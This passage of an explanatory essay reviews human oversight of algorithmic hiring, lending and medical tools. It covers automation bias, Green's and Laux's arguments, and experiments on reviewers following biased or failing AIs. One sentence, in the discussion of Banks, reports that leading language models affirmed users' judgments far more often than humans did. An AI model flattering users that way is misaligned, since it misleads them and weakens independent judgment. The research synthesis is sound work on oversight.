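Someone who reviews a hiring system's logs every month can find a gap between groups. This kind of review, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous, changes later decisions but comes too late for applicants the employer has already rejected. Baum and Laux also describe a person who sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. This person could decide in advance how large a gap the employer will tolerate.

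Any such limit depends on a standard of fairness, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether the employer's overseer would have to follow the developer's interpretation of fairness. If the employer and developer disagree, the same override can be correct by the employer's standard but a false alarm by the developer's.

### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

The table above uses the same hit rate however rare violations are, but in real work the rate would probably fall as violations became rarer. The chance that 100 consecutive cases contain no violation is 13% at a base rate of 2% and 82% at 0.2%. Sterz and colleagues note that people are especially prone to automation bias when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

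In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that asking people to oversee automated systems creates "an impossible task". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws on her article to explain the problem. Organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, at least in some respects, and then ask the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Automating part of a job can also make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. A manager who no longer assesses applicants from scratch may gradually lose the ability to notice a wrong score.

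A bored reviewer may stop overriding the tool, which lowers her false-alarm rate along with her hit rate. If she approves everything, the errors are the same ones the tool would have made alone. Her employer then pays her salary without preventing any errors, and may still believe that somebody is checking.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green bases a policy argument on these difficulties. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases on controversial American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

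Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these documents expect of them. Institutions can get around the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. People in many courts and agencies do have discretion to override algorithms, but Green reads the evidence as showing that people usually do so in the wrong cases. None of the seven documents defines meaningful input, but they suggest three ingredients: the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that the first two do not reliably improve decisions and that the third is very hard to achieve. He cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

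The second objection is that requiring oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, but if it does change sentences, it raises the same worries about error and due process that led the court to insist on discretion.

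Requiring oversight also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man based on a false facial-recognition match, representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

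Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 article Green cites, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. A hiring manager who has an afternoon to approve 400 scores could easily end up in this position. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she is not morally responsible for a violation she had no real chance of spotting, but her name is on the approval. Overseers seem to sense when they lack real control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. These results describe how the overseers felt, though, and an employer or a court may still blame them.

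Green's two objections are partly independent. Even a perfect overseer, he argues, would not make it right to use a system that violates human rights, and her oversight would make the system harder to oppose. His first objection is an empirical claim broader than the break-even condition supports. Whether people "cannot" oversee an algorithm depends on how often it errs, and the reviewer in the table cut a bad tool's errors from 2,000 to 1,200. Green answers that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive where a better tool is available or the agency can manage without one, but less so for a good tool whose rare mistakes are grave, because the employer might then reasonably count a missed violation as ten or twenty times as bad as a wrongful override.

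Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, shares Green's pessimism about the results of human oversight but objects to treating it as a single thing. Goldenfein argues that empirical researchers draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. He separates laws that treat the human as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as an input to a supply chain, and sees all three as tools that managers use to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. If so, a company could have its own good reasons to keep a reviewer who prevents no violations.

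### Replies that redesign the institution

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, Green would leave the decision mostly to the machine. He warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse, as the break-even condition predicts.

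If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must first show by experiment that they can do so effectively, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job. It must then publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. In effect, the agency would have to estimate *h*, *f* and *p* before launch, and its leaders would find it harder to blame a clerk afterwards.

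Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, largely agrees with Green's demand for evidence but sees a limit to it. People can agree that deaths and injuries are bad and count them, but they disagree about what a fair outcome is, so a report claiming that overseers protect fundamental rights may give an illusion of certainty.

Laux's own reply starts from the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democracies deal with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, for instance through elections and separate courts, and he carries this over to AI in six principles:

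- justification of the system and of those who oversee it;
- periodical mandates, such as rotating auditors before they grow too close to a client;
- collective decisions;
- limits on the power of any one oversight body;
- rights to appeal and to hold overseers to account;
- transparency about how the oversight works and how well.

The principles can conflict. For example, rotating an auditor away from a client also removes the knowledge that the auditor has built up. Laux expects all the principles that apply to a given role to improve incentives, but is much less sure that they improve competence.

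Suppose the reviewers in the example with 200 violations judge independently. If two reviewers must agree to override a decision, they catch 36% of violations and spoil only 0.25% of sound decisions, so errors fall from 200 to just over 150. If three reviewers decide by majority vote, they catch about 65% of violations and spoil about 0.7% of sound decisions, and errors fall to about 141. If either of two reviewers can override alone, errors rise to nearly 1,000. Laux considers two people almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, and suggests a third for the biometric checks that the AI Act requires. In this example, a pair can help because requiring agreement prevents most false alarms, but three reviewers catch far more violations.

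All of this depends on reviewers judging independently. Those who have seen the same score, or who share a prejudice about accents, will tend to make the same mistakes, and Laux himself warns that groups can amplify their members' errors.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI system grows out of her relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect, and is not a skill she carries from one workplace to another. An AI system can weaken those relationships. A confident-looking score gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague for advice, and Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 percent more often than humans did.

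This account applies to the accent problem, because a manager who talks regularly to the technician would hear about the eight-point gap. But conversation can also destroy the independence that makes a vote among reviewers worthwhile. An employer could try to get both benefits by having reviewers record a verdict before they discuss the case. Banks offers a theory of good oversight but does not measure whether closer relationships reduce violations.

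### The right to be heard

Laux lists a separate rationale for human review, which is that it may serve dignity and legitimacy even if it makes decisions no more accurate. Green sets out much of this case despite his criticism of human review. Public decisions should respond to a person's own circumstances, and philosophers have argued that justice to the individual requires human judgment wherever a decision calls for ethical or contextual analysis. Automated decisions also threaten due process when people receive no notice and cannot inspect or challenge them. Some research has found that people feel dehumanised when an algorithm evaluates them.

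Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Melanie Fink's view that people are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's output, but can provide the "ear" to which those affected are entitled. She concludes that organisations should define in advance what the human is for, and give that person tasks that people do well.

This defence has a drawback, because the reviewer may add errors. If she turns 200 errors into 570, the extra 370 people have also been wronged, and few of them would take comfort from the fact that a human did it. A hearing also does little for anyone's dignity if the listener can't change the outcome, so the condition of causal power still applies. But an employer could offer a hearing to everyone who wants one without letting any one reviewer overturn scores at will.

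Hearings may also improve accuracy, because wronged applicants are more likely to complain than those treated properly. Suppose that half of the 200 wronged applicants contest their decisions, together with 300 whom the tool treated properly. Violations now make up 25% of the files the reviewer reads. With the same hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 5%, she corrects 60 violations and overturns 15 correct decisions, so total errors fall from 200 to 155. She also reads only 400 files instead of 10,000. She may do better still, since an applicant can tell her things the file does not contain, such as that the microphone was broken.

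This arrangement does not help the other 100 wronged applicants, because they did not ask. An applicant who lost eight points for an accent would have to suspect that before asking.

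## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a discriminatory AI

Applying the break-even condition requires real hit rates and false-alarm rates, but the examples so far used invented ones. Experimenters can learn how reviewers behave by building an AI with a known bias and comparing the decisions people make with that AI, with a fair AI and with no AI. Two such experiments, one European and one American, differed greatly in how often people followed the AI, but in both, the AI's bias carried over into the final decisions.

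### The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, explain that they wanted the decisions to affect real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. As borrowers, they decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points that then grew to 300. They could repay nothing, but on average chose to repay 108.

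The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on the choice. A human resources professional earned four points for every sum the chosen applicant had got right, minus a wage of 100 points, so hiring someone with 61 correct sums earned 144 points, or about €6.20. A banker earned whatever the borrower repaid. The team paid each professional for one of their choices, and applicants earned a bonus only if a professional picked them. The scheme did not reward fairness. Professionals lost money if bias against women led them to turn down the applicant who was better at sums, and also if they rejected accurate advice because it came from a discriminatory AI.

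Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. In most pairs, the two applicants differed in gender or nationality. The screen showed each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and "interview score", which was based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI and 477 from a discriminatory one.

Both AIs were statistical models that predicted which applicants would perform well. The discriminatory one used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For the fair one, the team first tried reweighting the training data, but could not protect gender and nationality at the same time, so it left both out of the model. This lowered the hiring model's accuracy from 91% to 85%. Both figures may be too high, because the team had no separate set of applicants to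 test the models on.

Unlike the manager in the accent example, who could not have spotted the bias in any single file, these professionals could see it on the screen. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, such as a plus for being male and a minus for being female. The team also told everyone given the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

### How the bias got through

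The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but the professionals followed both equally. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair and accurate, despite the warning. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

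This is close to the worst case in signal detection theory, because a reviewer who rejects 45% of strong recommendations whether or not the AI discriminates has a hit rate no better than her false-alarm rate. The comparison is only rough, because the team measured how often each group was successful and did not label individual choices as violations.

Ignoring the advice also cost the professionals money. Those who hired without AI picked applicants who averaged 59 correct sums, which was no better than choosing at random. Those with the discriminatory AI picked applicants who averaged 60. If they had always followed its advice, their picks would have averaged 65 and they would have earned about 84 cents more each.

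Even so, the AI a professional had made a difference to who got the job or the loan.

| Advice | Effect on men and women | Effect on Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Professionals favoured women | Professionals favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The preference for women disappeared | The bias against Italians remained |
| Discriminatory AI | Choices shifted towards men | The bias against Italians grew |

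The fair AI reduced gender bias, which benefited men because the professionals had started out favouring women. It is less clear how far the discriminatory AI pushed the professionals towards men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues write in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that it turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. One passage of the fuller report instead describes it as offsetting the original preference for women. The nationality result is firmer, because the AI's grades for nationality clearly moved choices towards Germans, while its grades for gender had only a marginal influence.

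The bias against Italians came mainly from the German professionals, and it persisted when the AI was fair. An AI that doesn't address nationality gives a German banker no particular reason to stop preferring Germans. It is not obvious why the fair AI, which didn't address gender either, weakened the preference for women.

Whether human review helped depends on what it is compared with, as in the invented hiring example. The discriminatory AI would have strongly favoured men if it had decided alone. Professionals disregarded it nearly half the time, which must have weakened that preference, although random choices would have weakened it too. Professionals who had the discriminatory AI treated women and Italians less favourably than professionals who had no AI.

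The team later interviewed 13 of the professionals. They could tell their own prejudices apart from those of their employer and of society, but they saw it as their job to represent the employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that an overseer can lack the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues require simply by being loyal to her employer.

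### Wilson and colleagues' experiment with résumés

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed a biased AI far more closely. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 528 provided usable data. The largest group, 39%, reported a little experience hiring or managing staff.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The four candidates being compared were all men. Two were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who picked him had probably not been paying attention.

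To make the four qualified candidates equally good, the researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT-4o, asked 40 other people to rate them, and used the four most evenly matched for each job. They signalled race through names and through membership of groups such as a Black student association. Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and eight were badly paid, such as housekeeper.

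The researchers also simulated the AI's recommendations so they could set its bias exactly. The neutral version recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The moderately biased version either copied or reversed the racial preferences that three real language models had shown in a résumé-screening test. The severely biased version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Each participant chose once without AI, then once with each version in random order.

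The percentages below are estimates of how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

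Participants showed no significant preference for either group without AI or with the neutral version. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. With a severely biased AI, their shortlists favoured its preferred group 85% to 91% of the time, slightly less than the 100% that would have resulted from simply following the AI.

The researchers discarded every trial in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so each remaining shortlist contained three of the four qualified people, and the participant was in effect deciding which one to leave out. The headline figure of 90% therefore does not mean that participants accepted 90% of the AI's recommendations. The gap between equally qualified candidates was still very large. When the AI recommended only White candidates for a well-paid job, a White candidate got an interview about 95% of the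 time and a non-White candidate about 55% of the time.

The researchers discarded 774 of the 2,300 trials, which left 1,526. They dropped 345 (15%) because participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI had recommended each group.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by its bias. For well-paid jobs, when the AI recommended only non-White candidates, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no AI.

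Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy, the implicit association test (IAT), which many employers use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case pairing racial groups with high or low status. Participants took the test before screening résumés in half of the experiment's conditions and afterwards in the other half. Those who took it first chose up to 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for well-paid posts.

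This gain needs more research before it can be considered established. The order of the tasks and the status of the job had a significant combined effect (*p* = 0.006), but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. People's scores on the test also did not predict their choices, so the test may simply have reminded them about stereotypes. It may also have revealed that the study was about racial bias, which would give participants a reason to avoid showing any.

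### Why people ignored one AI and copied the other

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect how much people rely on an AI.

| | JRC experiment | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Members of an online research panel in the US |
| Pay | Rose with the chosen applicant's performance | Flat fee of $8.65 |
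| Visibility of the bias | Researchers explained it, and the screen graded gender and nationality | Researchers concealed the purpose of the study |
| Candidates | Differed in up to six characteristics | Four evenly matched candidates and one unqualified |
| Task | Choose one of two, 12 times | Choose three of five in four minutes, four times |
| Result | Picked the AI's strong favourite about 55% of the time | Favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time |

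The JRC results fit badly with the visibility of the bias as an explanation. If the warning had put professionals off the discriminatory AI, they would have followed the fair one more often, and they did not. Visibility may still matter when people notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with 260 participants and an AI that favoured German or Turkish candidates, in which people relied on the AI less once they noticed its bias. The JRC's professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, so many of them may not have taken in the warning.

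Pay doesn't explain the difference either. The JRC's professionals earned more by following the AI, while Wilson's participants earned the same whatever they did, so pay should have led the professionals to follow the AI more than Wilson's participants did. But the professionals stood to gain less than a euro, which is a weak incentive, and they complained in interviews that they never found out whether the AI's advice was any good.

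The choice of participants probably accounts for some of it. The professionals believed they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as interview performance. This fits the earlier finding that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. An experienced recruiter may be harder to sway than someone screening résumés for a flat fee, although the professionals in the JRC's hiring task did no better than chance despite their confidence.

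The most likely main cause is the design of the task. Wilson's team deliberately made the four qualified candidates equal in quality, but participants still had to leave one out. Following the AI's recommendation was the easiest way to break the tie, and it didn't mean passing over a better candidate. In the JRC experiment, applicants differed in education, income and other characteristics. The professionals had also just stated which of these they cared about and seen their answers repeated on the screen. They therefore had their own reasons to prefer one applicant, and an AI's grade was only one more consideration.

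Neither team varied these features separately, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, a biased AI will do the most harm where candidates are hard to tell apart. That is common in real recruitment, where an employer may have dozens of suitable applicants for a handful of interviews. An auditor who tested human review only on cases where one candidate was clearly better would also overestimate its effectiveness.

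### Advice that matches a stereotype

A reviewer might also accept biased advice only when it fits what she already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this selective adherence in experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in this sense.

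A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. This suggests that the prejudice was the participants' own and that the advice gave them an excuse to act on it.

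A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. On this evidence, selective adherence is a risk among the public, but it is less certain among officials who have recently seen a scandal over discrimination.

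Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found something similar among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Favouring advice that matches intuition can be reasonable when the intuition is good, because such advice is more likely to be right. It becomes a problem when the officer and the system share a prejudice, because their agreement then seems to confirm it.

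The JRC's evidence on selective adherence is weaker than it appears. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when its bias matched their own preferences. But a banker who prefers men will agree with an AI that favors men even if she never looks at its grades. The team also found that people's stated preferences did not affect their choices more when they had an AI, which is a better test of selective adherence.

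The same experiment also tested whether an unbiased AI could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. In the team's example, an employer hires a woman over a man only if the quality of her work would be at least 2 points higher. Her work would be of quality 7 and his of quality 6. A perfect AI would show the employer that the gap is 1, so the man would get the job. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign that the AI enabled such discrimination, but the professionals followed the fair AI so rarely that they had little chance to use it this way.

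Wilson and colleagues found the opposite of selective adherence among participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant. A severe bias moved these participants' choices by only about 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by about 49 points when it went against them. The researchers suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily and discount it. This was an exploratory analysis, but if the result holds, training reviewers to look out for well-known stereotypes would leave them exposed to biases they do not expect.

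### When the decisions are real

Participants in these experiments could lose at most a few euros or dollars. No rejected applicant could complain or sue, and no employer would see who had discriminated. The effect of higher stakes is hard to predict. A recruiter who could lose her job over a discrimination claim might check the AI more carefully, or she might follow it so she could blame it later. The JRC's interviews suggest that much would depend on what she thought her employer wanted.

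The participants also had no time to learn from experience. Wilson's participants made four decisions and the JRC's professionals made 12, and neither group found out how their decisions had turned out. Someone who used the same tool for a year might discover its weaknesses, or might stop looking for them because the tool was usually right.

The experiments also left out the rest of the organisation, such as the technician who monitors results across many applicants. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the JRC study for policymakers, calls for such continuous monitoring, clear guidelines on overriding the AI, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases. The JRC experiment showed that individual review was not enough, but it did not test whether any of these measures works better.

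*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment covering 19,545 applications to a selective American college, suggests that professionals can resist an algorithm when their decisions have real consequences. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score, and the researchers randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models had produced it. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even where the two models disagreed substantially. Danish recruitment data in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) are more encouraging because recruiters made an AI's recommendations fairer by gender.

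The admissions result is closer to the JRC's than to Wilson's, and it supports the view that professionals with plenty of other information give an algorithm little weight. However, the researchers did not give the officers discriminatory scores, so the experiment measured how much the scores influenced decisions, not whether officers could recognise a biased score. An officer who disregards every score keeps an algorithm's bias out of her decisions, but she also loses any useful information in the score, and her own biases remain.

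## Experiments on whether reviewers notice a failing AI, and what helps them

The AIs in the hiring experiments were biased by design. A tool can also start making errors after months of working well, because of a faulty update or a change in the people it assesses, and someone then has to notice. Most experiments on whether reviewers notice such failures come from medicine, where researchers can check each answer against a confirmed diagnosis.

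### An AI that fell from 90% to 0%

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 German-speaking physicians to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 were experienced. The team told everyone that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound also no longer matched its picture on the screen, a further clue that something had broken.

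The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them first answered each question without the advice, and the accuracy of these answers did not fall significantly. The recordings had therefore not become harder, so the advice was the likely cause of the decline.

In the first block, the physicians did worse than the AI would have done alone. From the second block on, they did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided physicians. A hospital could call this oversight a success or a failure, depending on whether it would otherwise have used the AI alone or no AI.

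The last block directly measures the hit rate, because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers. The physicians overrode 58% of the errors. The first block roughly indicates their false-alarm rate. The AI got one recording in ten wrong and the physicians got nearly two in ten wrong, so they must have rejected at least 10% of its correct answers, and about 21% if they caught all of its errors. Either way, they did not meet the break-even condition.

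Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Many physicians had therefore repeatedly disagreed with the AI without concluding that it was broken. Similarly, a hiring manager might override several bad scores without thinking to report a fault.

Someone with the confirmed diagnoses could have found the fault much sooner. The team had told the physicians that the AI recognised 97% of abnormal recordings and 89% of normal ones. An AI with those rates would make four or more errors in a block like the second one only about three times in 1,000. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect such failures, because they can track results across many patients with monitoring tools.

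The experiment's artificial conditions may have made the physicians perform worse or better than they would in practice. They had no patient to examine and no other test results. But they worked in a quiet room, and the AI deteriorated much faster than a real system might, which should have made the decline easier to notice.

### How far experience protects a reviewer

An earlier experiment found that experts follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

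| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer despite a wrong suggestion, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The AI may not have caused the whole drop. The researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so nobody knows how many of those 12 mammograms they would have graded correctly by themselves.

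Experience seems to have protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers called 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it. With only nine readers across three levels of experience, a few unusual people could have produced this pattern.

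A false mark on a mammogram at least draws the reader's attention to the place where the AI may be wrong, but when the AI misses a cancer, she has no mark to check. In a study covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at it. A hiring manager who reviews only the applications that an AI tool has flagged has the same difficulty.

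### Warnings

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning is the easiest way to try. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online volunteers. They invented a disease that participants could diagnose by checking whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI advised participants on 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

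The table gives error rates for the type of sample on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants received | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, described as "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI, described as "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, with no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
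| 2 | AI, with a general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | AI, with no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI, with a general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | AI, with no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments were encouraging. In the first, participants who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those given no figure, although the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. They did no worse on samples the AI got right, so the warning did not make them reject good advice. Their results did not differ significantly from those of participants told instead that 80% of recommendations were correct. In the second experiment, a general reminder that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors.

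The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People with the AI made errors on about a third of the affected samples, compared with 4% for people without it. A simple warning therefore does not reliably help reviewers while they are looking at wrong advice.

The warning may have helped after the AI was turned off. Unwarned people still repeated the AI's mistakes more often than people who had never used it, while warned people did not differ significantly from that group. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so this is only modest evidence.

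More than 80% of the participants with AI in the third experiment said they had detected errors in its advice. Their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%. Unlike most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, they knew that the AI was fallible. But knowing how often an AI errs isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong, and as a group they still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations.

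Warnings can also mislead reviewers. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people became less willing to trust a fair model after reading a warning about bias. In terms of signal detection theory, such a warning lowers reviewers' threshold for overriding the model without helping them tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Explanations

An explanation might help with that by showing the reviewer what a particular recommendation depends on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

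Each clinician then saw three cases with advice from a standard AI and three with advice from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the AI. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician had a chance to spot the problem.

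| AI's advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The result is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm. Even with a 7.2-point benefit, the clinicians would have done better without the biased AI.

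Explanations also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not significant. Vicente and Matute report that the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI.

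*Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online estimation task with 1,263 participants. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people recognise its bias but made their own decisions worse, perhaps because those who learned of the bias also rejected advice that would have helped them. For employers, this suggests using explanations to find out whether a tool needs fixing, but being much more cautious about using them to help managers correct individual scores.

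### Judging before seeing the advice

Sterz and colleagues suggested showing judges the risk score only after they had formed their own view. Early tests supported the idea. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which people estimated defendants' risk most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In another experiment, about choosing healthier food, people who answered before seeing the advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

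Schlicker's team expected the same result in the heart-sound experiment but did not find it. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups. But each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. A simple test of the last block alone, using the published averages, gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The experiment is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

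The confidence ratings suggest why. As the AI got worse, the physicians who judged first became less confident in their own initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI declined more slowly. They had read that it was 96% accurate, so when it repeatedly disagreed with them, they seem to have concluded that the mistakes were theirs. Judging first gave them an independent opinion, but it also showed them every disagreement with an AI that was supposedly more accurate than they were. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because the analysis was exploratory.

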